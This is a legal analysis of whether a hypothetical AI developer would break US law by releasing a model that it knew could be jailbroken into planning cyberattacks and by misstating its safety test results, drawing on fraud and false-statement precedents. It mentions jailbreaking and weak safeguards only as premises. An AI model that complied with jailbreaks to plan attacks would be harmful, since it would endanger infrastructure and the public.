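# Could an AI Developer's Handling of Dangerous Capabilities Break Existing US Law?

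## The hypothetical developer and how US law defines a crime

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release, partly to find dangerous capabilities. These are things a model can do that would materially help cause serious harm, such as mounting a damaging cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. US law has few rules written for a developer that finds one. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowing at large developers, is an exception. The other laws that might apply are broad and mostly older statutes on fraud, false statements, computer intrusion, helping others commit crimes and unfair business practices. How far those statutes apply to AI developers is largely untested. The answer matters to employees because many whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking.

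Bullock and Arnold (2025) pose the question through a hypothetical company in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, an essay published that June on the legal website Lawfare. The company trains a model that beats its competitors' latest releases on a wide range of benchmarks. A routine internal safety evaluation then shows that, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting that gets a model to ignore its restrictions), a user can have it plan and execute cyberattacks. The evaluators believe such attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under intense pressure to match other labs, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think users can easily get around, otherwise ignores the danger, and misrepresents the test results in public.

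Bullock and Arnold think an "enterprising prosecutor" might bring successful charges after a disaster, because the US has some very broad criminal laws that can be interpreted creatively. They also think it is highly uncertain at best whether the conduct is illegal. They make both points in passing while arguing for a whistleblower bill, and they name no criminal statute or prosecution. Testing their claim requires matching the facts to particular laws, and the facts involve two separate acts.

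The first act is releasing a model with a known danger still in it. The second is telling the public something false about the tests. To charge the first, a prosecutor generally needs a victim. Where no statute sets a safety standard for the product, selling it is not in itself a crime, and the closest offenses, such as reckless homicide under state law, require a death. The second act can be charged without a disaster, because fraud and false-statement charges concern the lie itself. The lie must still meet the statute's other conditions, which concern who heard it, whether it could have influenced them and, for federal wire fraud, whether the speaker was after money or property. The Supreme Court addressed that last condition in Ciminelli (2023) and Kousisis (2025). Bullock and Arnold's "aftermath of a disaster" therefore fits the first act better than the second, although a disaster also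 prompts investigators to look for lies.

### The mental state a crime requires

A crime traditionally combines a prohibited act with a guilty state of mind, or mens rea. Some crimes also require a harmful result, such as a death, and many require a circumstance, such as a statement being false. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a survey for Congress by one of its research attorneys, explains that a single offense can require different mental states for different elements. Motive is separate from mens rea, so a defendant with good motives can still be guilty.

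Federal law has never had a standard set of terms for a defendant's mental state. A commission that Congress set up in 1966 counted 78 different ones in Title 18, the main federal criminal code. Courts often look to the Model Penal Code, a model statute of 1962 that many states have adopted in whole or in part. It has four main levels, which the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates with a glass on a restaurant rooftop above a crowd. A patron who leaves the glass on the ledge without noticing that it might fall, when a reasonable person would have noticed, acts negligently. One who notices the danger and leaves it there anyway acts recklessly. One who drops the glass, believing that it will almost certainly hit someone, acts knowingly. One who throws it at a fan of a rival team, hoping to hit him, acts purposely.

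Most of the hypothetical developer's staff saw the risk, so their mental state was more culpable than negligence. Negligence would describe a manager who should have read the evaluation but did not. Federal criminal law seldom punishes negligence. One exception is the Clean Water Act, under which ordinary carelessness is enough for a misdemeanor. A small class of strict-liability offenses, usually involving hazards such as explosives or toxic substances, requires no guilty mind. A prosecutor would need an offense of this kind that covers AI models, but Bullock and Arnold describe AI development as almost totally unregulated.

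Recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, fits the first act best. The evaluation shows awareness of the risk, and the employees' low opinion of the safeguards suggests disregard. A defense lawyer could still make two arguments. First, awareness belongs to particular people, and the executives who approved the release may have believed that the safeguards worked. Courts disagree about how much awareness a prosecutor must show. Foster reports that, in cases under a statute on transporting migrants, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states) required that the defendant actually infer the risk, while the Eleventh Circuit spoke of ignoring facts that clearly pointed to it. Second, the lawyer could argue that the risk was not "unjustifiable". The test under the Model Penal Code is whether the conduct grossly deviated from what a law-abiding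 person would do in the same situation, and a developer whose rivals ship comparable models with comparable safeguards would argue that it did not.

Whether recklessness is enough for a conviction depends a good deal on whether a state or the federal government brings the case. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness is enough whenever a statute does not specify a mental state. Federal courts typically require at least knowledge when a statute is silent, and Foster treats recklessness as much less central to federal crimes than knowledge or intent. A charge over the danger itself is therefore more likely to come from a state prosecutor than a federal one.

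Knowledge of a result requires more than recklessness, because the person must be aware that the result is practically certain. In United States v. Carr (2002), a man set fire to an apartment building and an occupant died. Mailboxes, gas meters and parked cars made it obvious that people lived there. The appeals court held that these signs supported a finding of recklessness, but that the sentencing judge could not find knowledge without first finding that the man was practically certain of a death. An AI evaluator who thinks an attack would be devastating if somebody carried it out is further from certainty than the arsonist was, since the attack depends on a stranger's decision.

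Whoever wrote the public statement about the test results after reading the evaluation knew that the statement was false, because the true results were already in the company's files and did not have to be predicted. Many federal statutes say "willfully", which commonly also requires the defendant to have known that the conduct was unlawful in general, but not which law it broke. That is harder to prove than falsity, but a developer with a legal department will struggle to claim that it thought lying to customers was lawful.

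Purpose is the most culpable mental state, and a prosecutor almost certainly could not prove it for the first act, because nobody at the hypothetical developer wants a power grid to fail. This matters because attempt, conspiracy and accomplice liability (responsibility for intentionally helping someone else's crime) generally require that the defendant wanted the crime to happen. Purpose is plausible for the second act, because the company is under pressure to sell a competitive model and a prosecutor could argue that it lied to sell it.

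### Willful blindness

A company might try to avoid meeting a crime's knowledge requirement by not learning the relevant facts. The US Supreme Court gave the leading statement of the rule against this in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. A Hong Kong manufacturer, Pentalpha, bought a competitor's fryer abroad, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed the patent and cleared the product.

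The law at issue required knowledge, and the Court held that willful blindness satisfies that requirement. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness. It rejected the lower court's test, "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", as too weak on both conditions, but upheld the verdict because the concealment from the lawyer met the stricter test.

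The case was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, where nearly every federal appeals court already applied it. Justice Kennedy dissented, but his view has not prevailed. He wrote that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not broaden a statute by analogy. He also objected that the Court seemed to be approving the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge without hearing from criminal defense lawyers.

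On Bullock and Arnold's facts, a prosecutor hardly needs the willful blindness doctrine, because the company ran the test and saw the result. The doctrine would matter if an executive suspected that the safeguards fail and ordered the team to cancel the test that would confirm it, or hired an outside evaluator and withheld the jailbreak results, much as Pentalpha withheld information from its lawyer. Either step looks like a deliberate action to avoid learning a fact. Merely testing too little does not, even if it is poor practice. The doctrine also doesn't make awareness that attacks might happen count as knowledge that they will.

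### Whose mind counts as the company's

Because a company has no mind of its own, the law attributes its employees' mental states to it. Under the rule called respondeat superior, which the Supreme Court accepted for crimes in New York Central (1909), a company is criminally liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if the company never benefits. Foster notes that a compliance program forbidding the conduct does not prevent liability. The Model Penal Code is narrower and, for most crimes, bases a company's liability on the conduct of its board and senior managers.

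The federal rule is easy to meet for the hypothetical developer if one employee has the whole guilty mind. If a product manager who had read the evaluation wrote the false statement to help the launch, the company is as exposed to liability as the manager. The case is harder when the knowledge is spread across employees. For example, the evaluators might have known the results, while the person who drafted the announcement had never seen them and relied on an earlier, more favorable summary. No single employee would then have made the statement knowing it was false.

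Courts disagree on whether a prosecutor may combine what different employees knew to prove what a company knew. The First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987) is the main authority for allowing this. A jury convicted the bank of 31 violations of a law on reporting large cash transactions, after the judge told jurors that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies could otherwise escape liability by dividing up information among employees.

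The main authority on the other side is the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010). The government had sued a contractor for hiding conflicts of interest while it advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the trial judge told the jury to pool the knowledge of every employee. The appeals court threw out the fraud judgment. It said that pooling could turn a failure of internal communication into fraud by combining pieces of information that each employee held innocently. It also read the bank case narrowly, noting that even there the proof of wrongful intent had rested on specific employees. The Second Circuit took a similar approach to private securities suits in *Jackson v. Abernathy*. According to the law firm Proskauer's note on that ruling, *Corporate scienter requires link between employees with knowledge and the alleged misstatements*, investors must show some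 connection between the employees who knew of the misconduct and the company's public statements.

The bank case concerned a duty to report, but pooling looks weakest where the crime is a lie told with intent to deceive. A fraud case against the hypothetical developer would need someone who knew the results and helped make the statement. Bullock and Arnold do not say whether that person exists. Such a person probably does exist in a company whose safety team briefs the executives who approve a launch, and a written warning from an employee is the kind of evidence that would prove it.

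### Prosecution, civil enforcement and private suits

Bullock and Arnold ask whether the company's conduct is "unlawful", but their answer covers only criminal charges. Conduct can break the law without being a crime, and the same lie can lead to three kinds of case.

| | Who brings it | Usual standard of proof | What the defendant faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Federal or state prosecutors | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Prison for individuals; fines and court supervision for companies |
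| Civil enforcement | A government agency, the Justice Department or a state attorney general | More likely than not | Civil penalties, repayment, court orders and sometimes multiplied damages |
| Private suit | An injured customer, investor or competitor | More likely than not | Damages and court orders |

The Bank of New England case was a prosecution and the fryer dispute was a private suit between competitors, but the nuclear contractor's case shows how much civil enforcement can cost a defendant. The jury found about $1.97 million in damages. The trial judge tripled it, as the False Claims Act provides, and added $577,500 in penalties, for a total of about $6.5 million before the appeal. The required mental state was also easier to prove, because the Act counts reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. A government lawyer who doubts that a jury would convict the hypothetical developer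 could still bring a civil case on the same documents, if a civil statute covers them.

### Why the answer is uncertain

Prosecutors have room to try new theories because Congress wrote many criminal statutes in general terms. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practicing lawyers, rates the present risk that developers face criminal liability for harm their models cause as probably low, but warns that aggressive prosecutors may test charges based on lesser mental states, partly to create precedent. Justice Department policy currently leans against such charges. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said in August 2025 that developers of neutral tools who have no criminal intent should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He was speaking to a cryptocurrency audience, and a later administration can change the policy. The policy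 also does not help a developer accused of lying about its own tests.

Two legal principles make it harder to bring charges that rest on a novel reading of a statute. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires fair notice, which means a criminal statute must be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids. The rule of lenity directs courts to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, although judges usually apply it only after the ordinary tools of interpretation have failed.

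The Supreme Court has used this kind of reasoning to reject several broad readings of criminal laws. Skilling v. United States (2010) is the closest to the hypothetical. Prosecutors argued that Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, had deprived shareholders of his "honest services" by misrepresenting the company's finances. The Court, worried that the phrase was too vague, confined it to bribes and kickbacks. Yates v. United States (2015) involved a fisherman who had undersized grouper thrown overboard. The government charged him under a law, passed after the Enron scandal, against destroying any "tangible object" to impede an investigation, and the Court held that the law did not cover fish. In Fischer v. United States (2024), which arose from the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, the Court limited a ban on obstructing official proceedings to conduct that impairs, or tries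 to impair, the records, objects or other things used in them.

These decisions would be an obstacle for a prosecutor who stretched a statute to cover the release of a risky model. They would protect the developer less against charges over the misstated results. Skilling's victory did little for him, because prosecutors had also relied on ordinary securities fraud, and the appeals court upheld his convictions in 2011. Lying to people for their money is the core of fraud law, so prosecutors could charge it without a new legal theory, though they would still have to prove the elements of the crime.

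All three rulings came years after the conduct, and Bullock and Arnold make the same point about new technology with an example from civil law. When Napster began letting people swap music files in 1999, it was unclear whether the service was illegal. By the time courts had settled that, other services with slightly different technology had replaced it, and lower courts found those lawful. The Supreme Court reversed those rulings in 2005.

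The comparison has limits. Those were copyright suits, where the defendant's liberty was not at stake and lenity had no role. Napster's users were also copying songs from the start, so the record companies could sue over an injury immediately. A model with a dangerous capability may not injure anyone for years, and a court may not have a chance to rule on its release until it does. An employee who reads the evaluation has to decide well before then whether to report it.

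## False safety claims to investors and customers: Theranos, Takata and Nate

The hypothetical developer's lie about its test results would most likely lead to a charge of wire fraud or, if investors heard it, securities fraud. Both offenses punish deception, whether or not it concerns safety. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by material deception. Securities fraud, as prosecutors usually charge it, is deception connected with buying or selling a security, such as a company's shares. A statement is material if it could influence the decision of the person who receives it.

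| | Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | Securities fraud (Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A scheme that relies on a material falsehood | A material false statement, a misleading half-truth or another deceptive scheme |
| Link to money | The scheme aims to obtain money or property | The deception is connected with the purchase or sale of a security |
| Mental state | Intent to defraud | Willfulness for a crime; recklessness is enough in a civil case |
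| Communication | An interstate or foreign wire, such as an email, a web page or a bank transfer | The mail, interstate communications or a stock exchange |
| Maximum prison term | 20 years | 20 years |

A scheme can be wire fraud even if it fails. In Neder v. United States (1999), a case about a property developer's false statements to banks, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the lie was material, but need not prove that the victim relied on it or lost money. Wire fraud also requires the use of electronic communications, which is rarely in dispute for a company that does business online.

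### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a Silicon Valley company that claimed to have reinvented the blood test. Trial evidence showed that she told investors its device could run dozens of tests on a single drop of blood, according to ABC7 News' *Court denies ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes' petition* (2025). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, alleged in a civil case that the device could perform only a few tests and that Theranos ran most samples on modified commercial machines. The SEC said the company had raised more than $700 million. Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on fraud cases against technology companies. She paid a $500,000 penalty and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company.

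In the criminal case, a federal jury in San Jose convicted Holmes in January 2022 of one count of conspiracy and three of wire fraud, all concerning investors. It acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three other investor counts.

Investors dealt with Holmes herself before wiring millions of dollars, while a patient typically saw an advertisement or followed a doctor's order and paid a small sum for a test. One juror said afterwards that Holmes had seemed a step removed from the patients. To convict her on the patient counts, the jury had to find that she schemed to take patients' money, and proof that her company gave them unreliable results was not enough.

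An acquittal sets no precedent, so the verdict does not establish that lying to patients is lawful. Nor does it show that such lies are especially hard to prosecute. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president, faced an identical indictment at a separate trial, and his jury convicted him on all 12 counts, including those about patients, as Piedmont Exedra reports in *'Half-truths and outright lies'*. Balwani had overseen the laboratory, which may account for the difference, but juries do not give reasons.

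A less famous pretrial ruling is better evidence about the law. In February 2020 the trial judge dismissed the parts of the charges concerning doctors, and patients whose insurers had paid, because the government had not alleged that the deception took money or property from them. Those patients might have received a wrong diagnosis, but wire fraud law does not address that injury.

In *USA v. Holmes* (2025), an opinion by Judge Nguyen, the Ninth Circuit affirmed the convictions of Holmes and Balwani, their prison sentences of 135 and 155 months respectively, and a $452 million restitution order. The court denied Holmes a rehearing in May 2025 and affirmed the convictions again that December in an *Order and Amended Opinion*. A petition for Supreme Court review was filed in May 2026.

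### Takata

Takata, a Japanese manufacturer, sold airbag systems to most of the world's large carmakers. The inflators, which fill the bag with gas in a crash, had to meet the carmakers' specifications, and Takata had to supply test data showing that they did. Some inflators failed the tests, and a few ruptured. Takata admitted that from about 2000 to 2015 its employees gave the carmakers false and manipulated data. They continued after inflators had begun to rupture in cars on the road and spray metal fragments at the people inside.

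In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to one count of wire fraud, and a federal judge in Detroit accepted the plea the next month. The company owed $1 billion: a $25 million fine, $850 million in restitution to carmakers and $125 million for people injured by the airbags. Prosecutors also indicted three executives based in Japan, but no US trial has followed.

US regulators had by then linked at least 11 deaths in the country to the inflators, but the charge did not depend on those deaths. Prosecutors had to prove that Takata lied to its customers to sell them inflators, so the victims of the crime were the carmakers, who received most of the restitution. The case supports the argument that fraud law could apply to the hypothetical developer, because it shows that a company can be guilty of defrauding its customers about a danger that falls mainly on other people. But the carmakers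 also had a large financial stake, since defective inflators exposed them to recalls and lawsuits. A company that buys access to an AI model may not have a comparable stake, depending on what it uses the model for.

### Nate

Albert Saniger's case is the closest of the three to AI, but the claims against him are still allegations. Saniger founded Nate, a New York startup whose shopping app was supposed to complete purchases on any retail website with one tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). They say he told investors that AI handled the purchases when the automation rate was "effectively zero". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center allegedly entered the orders by hand.

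The SEC's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a parallel civil case, says that an investment fund's employee asked Saniger during background checks in February 2020 how often a human had to step in. He said automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually all orders manually at the time. That fund and another each invested $4 million within about five weeks. A later round raised about $34 million, bringing the total to about $42 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors.

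Both the SEC and prosecutors emphasize what Saniger knew. The SEC says that engineers regularly told him they had not built a working AI, and that an employee confirmed to him in a June 2021 message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". He allegedly forbade the engineers to discuss their progress with other staff and had them secretly complete investors' test purchases during demonstrations. Prosecutors add that he restricted access to a dashboard displaying the rate and called the figures a trade secret. If they can prove this, they will not need to combine the knowledge of different employees, because Saniger both received the engineers' reports and spoke to investors.

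MLex reported in December 2025 that Saniger had pleaded not guilty and that a court had released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. As of June 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel, his pretrial motions were due in September and the court had set a status conference for November 5, 2026. The firm describes the case as the first over AI disclosures to head for trial, so it could give companies their first look at how the two sides argue such a case before a jury.

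The Nate case may not settle much new law. The D&O Diary (2025), a blog on the liability of company directors and officers, describes the alleged conduct as ordinary fraud that happens to involve AI. Juries already convict founders for claiming that unfinished software works. In August 2026, a California jury found that Japheth Dillman had deceived investors in his cryptocurrency startup by saying its automatic trading platform was running (Law360, *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*). The counts were wire fraud and conspiracy, and the loss was nearly $1 million (Faridi, 2026, *Gaming Company Founder Convicted Of Allegedly Defrauding Investors*).

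Theranos, Nate and the trading startup were accused of selling technology that did not do what they claimed. The hypothetical developer's model works, and its buyers may get everything they wanted from it. Its lawyers would emphasize this difference, and two recent Supreme Court decisions determine how much it matters.

### The money or property requirement

Ciminelli v. United States (2023) concerned a state-backed redevelopment project in Buffalo, New York, worth about $750 million. Louis Ciminelli wanted the project for his construction company. He and others arranged for the nonprofit that ran the selection to write its requirements around the company's strengths, while the process appeared competitive. At trial, prosecutors relied on a theory, accepted for decades by the federal appeals court in New York, that a person commits fraud by depriving someone of valuable information needed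 for an economic decision. They did not try to prove that Ciminelli had schemed to take the nonprofit's money in the ordinary sense.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the theory because the wire fraud statute protects only money and traditional forms of property, and a right to accurate information is neither. The hypothetical developer therefore would not commit wire fraud merely by depriving the public of the information people needed to judge the model's risks, even if that were the most serious wrong it committed.

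Kousisis v. United States (2025) was more favorable to prosecutors. Stamatios Kousisis and a painting contractor won work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, as the government contracts required. The business they named only passed paperwork along and added a markup. The painting was satisfactory, so the defendants argued that Pennsylvania's transportation department had received what it paid for and lost nothing.

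The Court upheld the convictions. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property through a material lie, and the contract payments were money. The statute does not require that the defendant intended to leave the victim worse off financially, so tricking someone into a deal can be fraud even if the deal is fair.

The two rulings are consistent because the prosecutors in Kousisis identified money paid as a result of the lie. Money was also paid in Ciminelli, but the government had based its case on the lost information and could not switch theories on appeal.

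Under Kousisis, the hypothetical developer could not defend itself by showing that the model performed well or that the investors' shares went up. A prosecutor must still show that getting money was an aim of the lie. In Kelly v. United States (2020), the Supreme Court threw out the fraud convictions of New Jersey officials who had invented a traffic study to justify closing bridge lanes, because their aim was to punish a mayor and their use of public employees' time was incidental. A company that lied about its model only to avoid embarrassing headlines could make a similar argument.

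### Material facts, opinions and half-truths

Since Kousisis, arguments in fraud cases are likely to focus more on materiality. The parties in Kousisis did not dispute it, but Justice Thomas wrote separately to question whether the promise about the supplier had mattered to the state. Courts disagree on how important a lie must be to count as material. The Ninth Circuit applied a demanding standard in United States v. Milheiser (2024), where telemarketers had sold printer toner by pretending to be the customer's usual supplier and claiming that prices were about to rise. The court vacated their convictions because the jury could have convicted them for any lie that might influence a sale. It held that the lie had to concern the nature of the bargain, such as the product's price or quality. It is unclear how much of that reasoning survives Kousisis, but lawyers for a San Francisco AI developer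 would raise it.

In securities cases, the test is whether a reasonable investor would probably have considered the fact important given the other information available. Under either test, courts dismiss some statements as too vague to influence anyone. In Singh v. Cigna Corp. (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had described its commitment to integrity and its compliance procedures before regulators found serious failings. The appeals court held that the statements were too generic for investors to rely on. Courts would probably also dismiss an AI company's claim that it takes safety seriously. They would not dismiss a claim that testers failed to break the safeguards in 500 attempts, because a reader can act on it and a prosecutor can check it against the test records.

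Opinions fall somewhere between the two. Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks. In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), a civil suit over the documents for a share offering, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if the speaker omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company that declares its conduct lawful without having consulted a lawyer could be liable for that kind of omission. Lower courts have since applied this reasoning to claims under Rule 10b-5.

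Saying "We believe our safeguards are effective" would therefore give the hypothetical developer some protection, but less than it might expect. The statement is false if the executives who approved it agreed with the employees who thought users could easily get around the safeguards. If the executives sincerely disagreed, prosecutors would have to look at how much contrary evidence the executives had. The Court observed that investors do not expect every fact to support an opinion, and gave the example of one junior lawyer who doubts a practice that several senior colleagues have approved. A lone evaluator's objection might be comparable, but the developer would find it much harder to justify leaving out a test that the model failed if the team that ran it stood by the result.

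The developer might also say nothing about the cyber tests. In Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners (2024), a company that stored fuel oil had not told investors how a coming international limit on sulfur in shipping fuel could affect its business. Its share price fell about 41% after it announced a drop in contracted storage. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements prohibits half-truths, which omit something needed to make the speaker's statements accurate, but not pure silence. The Court compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

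A developer that publishes nothing about cyberattacks probably hasn't committed securities fraud by that omission alone, though another law may require disclosure. But if it reports that its model refused every harmful request in testing, and omits that the model complied after a little jailbreaking, it has told a half-truth. Courts in wire fraud cases also treat deliberate half-truths as deception.

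### The same false result for three audiences

Suppose the developer writes, "Our tests found that the model could not carry out a damaging cyberattack, even after jailbreaking." This is a specific claim about a past event, and the evaluation contradicts it. The developer could easily put the same sentence in a public system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and testing), an investor presentation and a contract with a business customer, though Bullock and Arnold mention only public statements.

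The versions are much the same in three ways: the claim is false, it is sent over the internet, and proving intent depends on whether someone who knew the results helped make the statement. They differ in the decision the statement could influence and in the money at stake.

A false result in the system card would reach the most people but give a prosecutor the weakest case. Many readers pay the company nothing. Researchers and journalists may have been badly misled, but after *Ciminelli*, losing accurate information does not count as losing property. A prosecutor would have to focus on paying subscribers and show that the company published the false result partly to get their money.

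Materiality would still be a problem. A subscriber who wants help writing emails may not care whether a stranger could use the same model to attack a power grid. The developer would cite Milheiser and argue that its customers got the product they ordered at the price they agreed to pay. The prosecutor's best answer would be internal evidence that the company expected to lose sales if it disclosed the true result. Civil consumer-protection law is a better fit for misled customers. Deceiving a government body that reads the card raises a separate set of offenses. There is usually no securities fraud here if the company is private and nobody used the card to sell shares.

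The money element is easy to prove for the investor presentation, because the company wants an investment and the investors wire it. Under Kousisis, it doesn't matter whether their shares later rise. Prosecutors could add securities fraud, because the shares of a private company are securities, as the charges against Saniger illustrate.

The argument that the lie was material is strong but not certain to succeed. A severe cyber danger could delay a release, attract lawsuits or lead governments to restrict the model, and a reasonable investor would want to know about those risks. The developer might reply that professional investors were investing for growth and already knew that every leading model carries risks. It might even claim that the hidden result would have impressed them, since it showed how capable the model was. These replies would be much weaker if an investor had specifically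 asked about the cyber tests, as the fund asked Saniger about human involvement. If the company made the presentation after the investment closed, it did not obtain that money through the lie, though the lie might help it raise the next round.

A bank or hospital group may demand safety results before it signs a contract for access to a model. If the contract includes a false result, that shows the result mattered to the customer, and the claim is arguably part of the bargain even under the Ninth Circuit's stricter test. The customer's fees satisfy the property requirement. The false claim is not securities fraud, because the customer is buying a service.

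Takata is the obvious precedent, and prosecutors have since charged individuals on similar facts. In August 2025 they accused two inspectors of billing a New York utility for gas pipeline safety tests they had never carried out. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Safety Inspectors Charged With Fabricating Hundreds Of Gas Pipeline Test Results* that the men x-rayed the same weld twice and passed off the second image as a different weld. The charges are unproven. Materiality is also simpler here than it would be for a customer paying for a model, because the utility was paying for the tests themselves.

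Breaking a promise is not fraud, which creates a problem for the contract version that the other two versions do not have. In 2016 the Second Circuit overturned a civil penalty of about $1.27 billion against Countrywide, a mortgage lender accused of selling poor-quality loans under contracts that promised good ones, because the government had not proved that anyone intended to deceive the buyers when the contracts were signed. AI contracts often cover several versions of a model. If the developer's statement was true of the version it had when it signed, and it later supplied a more dangerous one without telling the customer, the customer may have only a contract claim. If an employee sent new false results with the later version to keep the customer paying, the customer would again have a fraud case.

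On these facts, the investor version seems strongest for a prosecutor because it fits two statutes and involves the largest sums. The contract version is nearly as strong if the company knew the statement was false when it signed. The system card may be more useful as evidence in those cases than as the basis for a separate charge, for instance if the sales team sent investors or customers a link to it.

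### If the shares are publicly traded

A system card creates much more legal risk for a company listed on a stock exchange. Since SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur (1968), a case about a mining company's misleading press release, federal courts have held that a public statement can be connected with share trading if a reasonable investor would rely on it, even if the company isn't selling shares at the time. Trevor Milton, founder of the truck maker Nikola, promoted his company to small investors through tweets and media appearances, and a jury convicted him of securities and wire fraud in 2022. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025 while his appeal was pending.

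Prosecutors would also be able to use Section 1348 of Title 18, passed after the Enron scandal, which punishes schemes to defraud in connection with the securities of companies that must register with or report to the SEC. The maximum sentence is 25 years. Such companies must file regular financial reports certified by their chief executive and chief financial officer, so a false safety claim in a filing puts those two officers personally at risk.

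Kubient, an advertising technology company, is a small-scale example of a company presenting invented AI results to public investors. In its initial public offering documents, it claimed that its AI software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented far more advertising fraud than rival products. The SEC alleged that the company had analyzed no actual data. Quinn Emanuel notes that Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day.

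Civil liability is broader still. The SEC can bring a Rule 10b-5 case over reckless statements, and part of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act requires only negligence when a company is selling securities. Those rules also apply to private companies, but a publicly traded company can face class actions on behalf of thousands of shareholders as well. Under Basic v. Levinson (1988), courts can presume that these investors relied on a false public statement because the share price in an efficient market reflects it. A shareholder who never read the system card could therefore sue, provided the share price fell when the truth came out.

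In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing it would draw regulators' attention. In its next quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that the risks it had previously described, which included possible security and privacy failures, had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit revived the shareholders' suit in 2021, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by warning that a problem might occur when it already has. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle. Shareholders of a listed AI developer could make the same argument if the company warned that users "may" get around its safeguards after its own tests had shown that they can.

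## False statements to regulators: Boeing, Volkswagen and Cruise

Some federal laws prohibit deceiving the government even when the liar does not want money or property, so Ciminelli's limits on wire fraud would not help a company that misled a regulator. If the hypothetical developer sent its false test result to a federal agency, prosecutors would look first at three statutes.

| | False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Conspiracy to defraud the United States (18 U.S.C. 371) | Falsifying records (18 U.S.C. 1519) |
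|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Making a material false statement to the federal government, or concealing a material fact from it by a trick or scheme | Agreeing with someone else to obstruct a government function by dishonest means, with at least one step to carry out the plan | Falsifying, hiding or destroying a record or document |
| Mental state | Knowledge and willfulness | Intent to obstruct the function by deceit | Knowledge, plus intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation or other federal business |
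| Maximum prison term | 5 years in most cases | 5 years | 20 years |

Section 1001 covers the widest range of everyday statements. The statement can be oral, unsworn and voluntary, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *909. False Statement*, a page of its archived manual for prosecutors. The agency does not have to believe the lie. The mental state is harder to prove because, since 2014, the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" means the speaker knew that making the statement was unlawful. *DOJ Shifts Stance On False Statements Prosecutions*, by Athey, Farhat and Melzer, describes this change as friendlier to defendants.

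Section 371 also covers agreements to commit any other federal crime, but its "defraud" clause does not require another crime. The Supreme Court has held since 1924 that the clause covers obstructing a lawful government function by deceit, even if the government loses no money. Two employees of one company can form the conspiracy, which makes the company liable too.

In Yates, the Supreme Court held that Section 1519 did not cover a fisherman's grouper. That ruling would not help an AI developer, because its test logs are records in the ordinary sense. The law applies even if no investigation is under way when someone falsifies a record, as long as the person intends to influence a federal matter, including one that has not yet begun.

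### When silence is a crime

Section 1001 covers concealment as well as lying, but prosecutors generally must show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the concealed fact. Courts usually look for that duty in a statute, a regulation or a government form. Without this requirement, anyone who spoke to a federal official could face prosecution for leaving something out.

The leading case concerned David Safavian, chief of staff at the agency that manages federal property. He asked the agency's ethics office whether he could join the lobbyist Jack Abramoff on a golf trip to Scotland, without explaining that Abramoff wanted his help with two government properties. Prosecutors argued that once Safavian started to speak, he had to disclose every relevant fact. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument and overturned his concealment convictions because no specific rule required the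 disclosure. At a retrial that December, a jury convicted him of making false statements and obstruction.

A later case shows that people can have a duty to disclose even when they seem to be volunteering information. Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel, had written to the Justice Department about his law firm's work for Ukraine. The trial judge found that he had such a duty, but a jury acquitted him in 2019. Law Journal Newsletters' *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) contrasts the two rulings and advises companies that volunteer information to check whether they have left out anything they are arguably bound to disclose.

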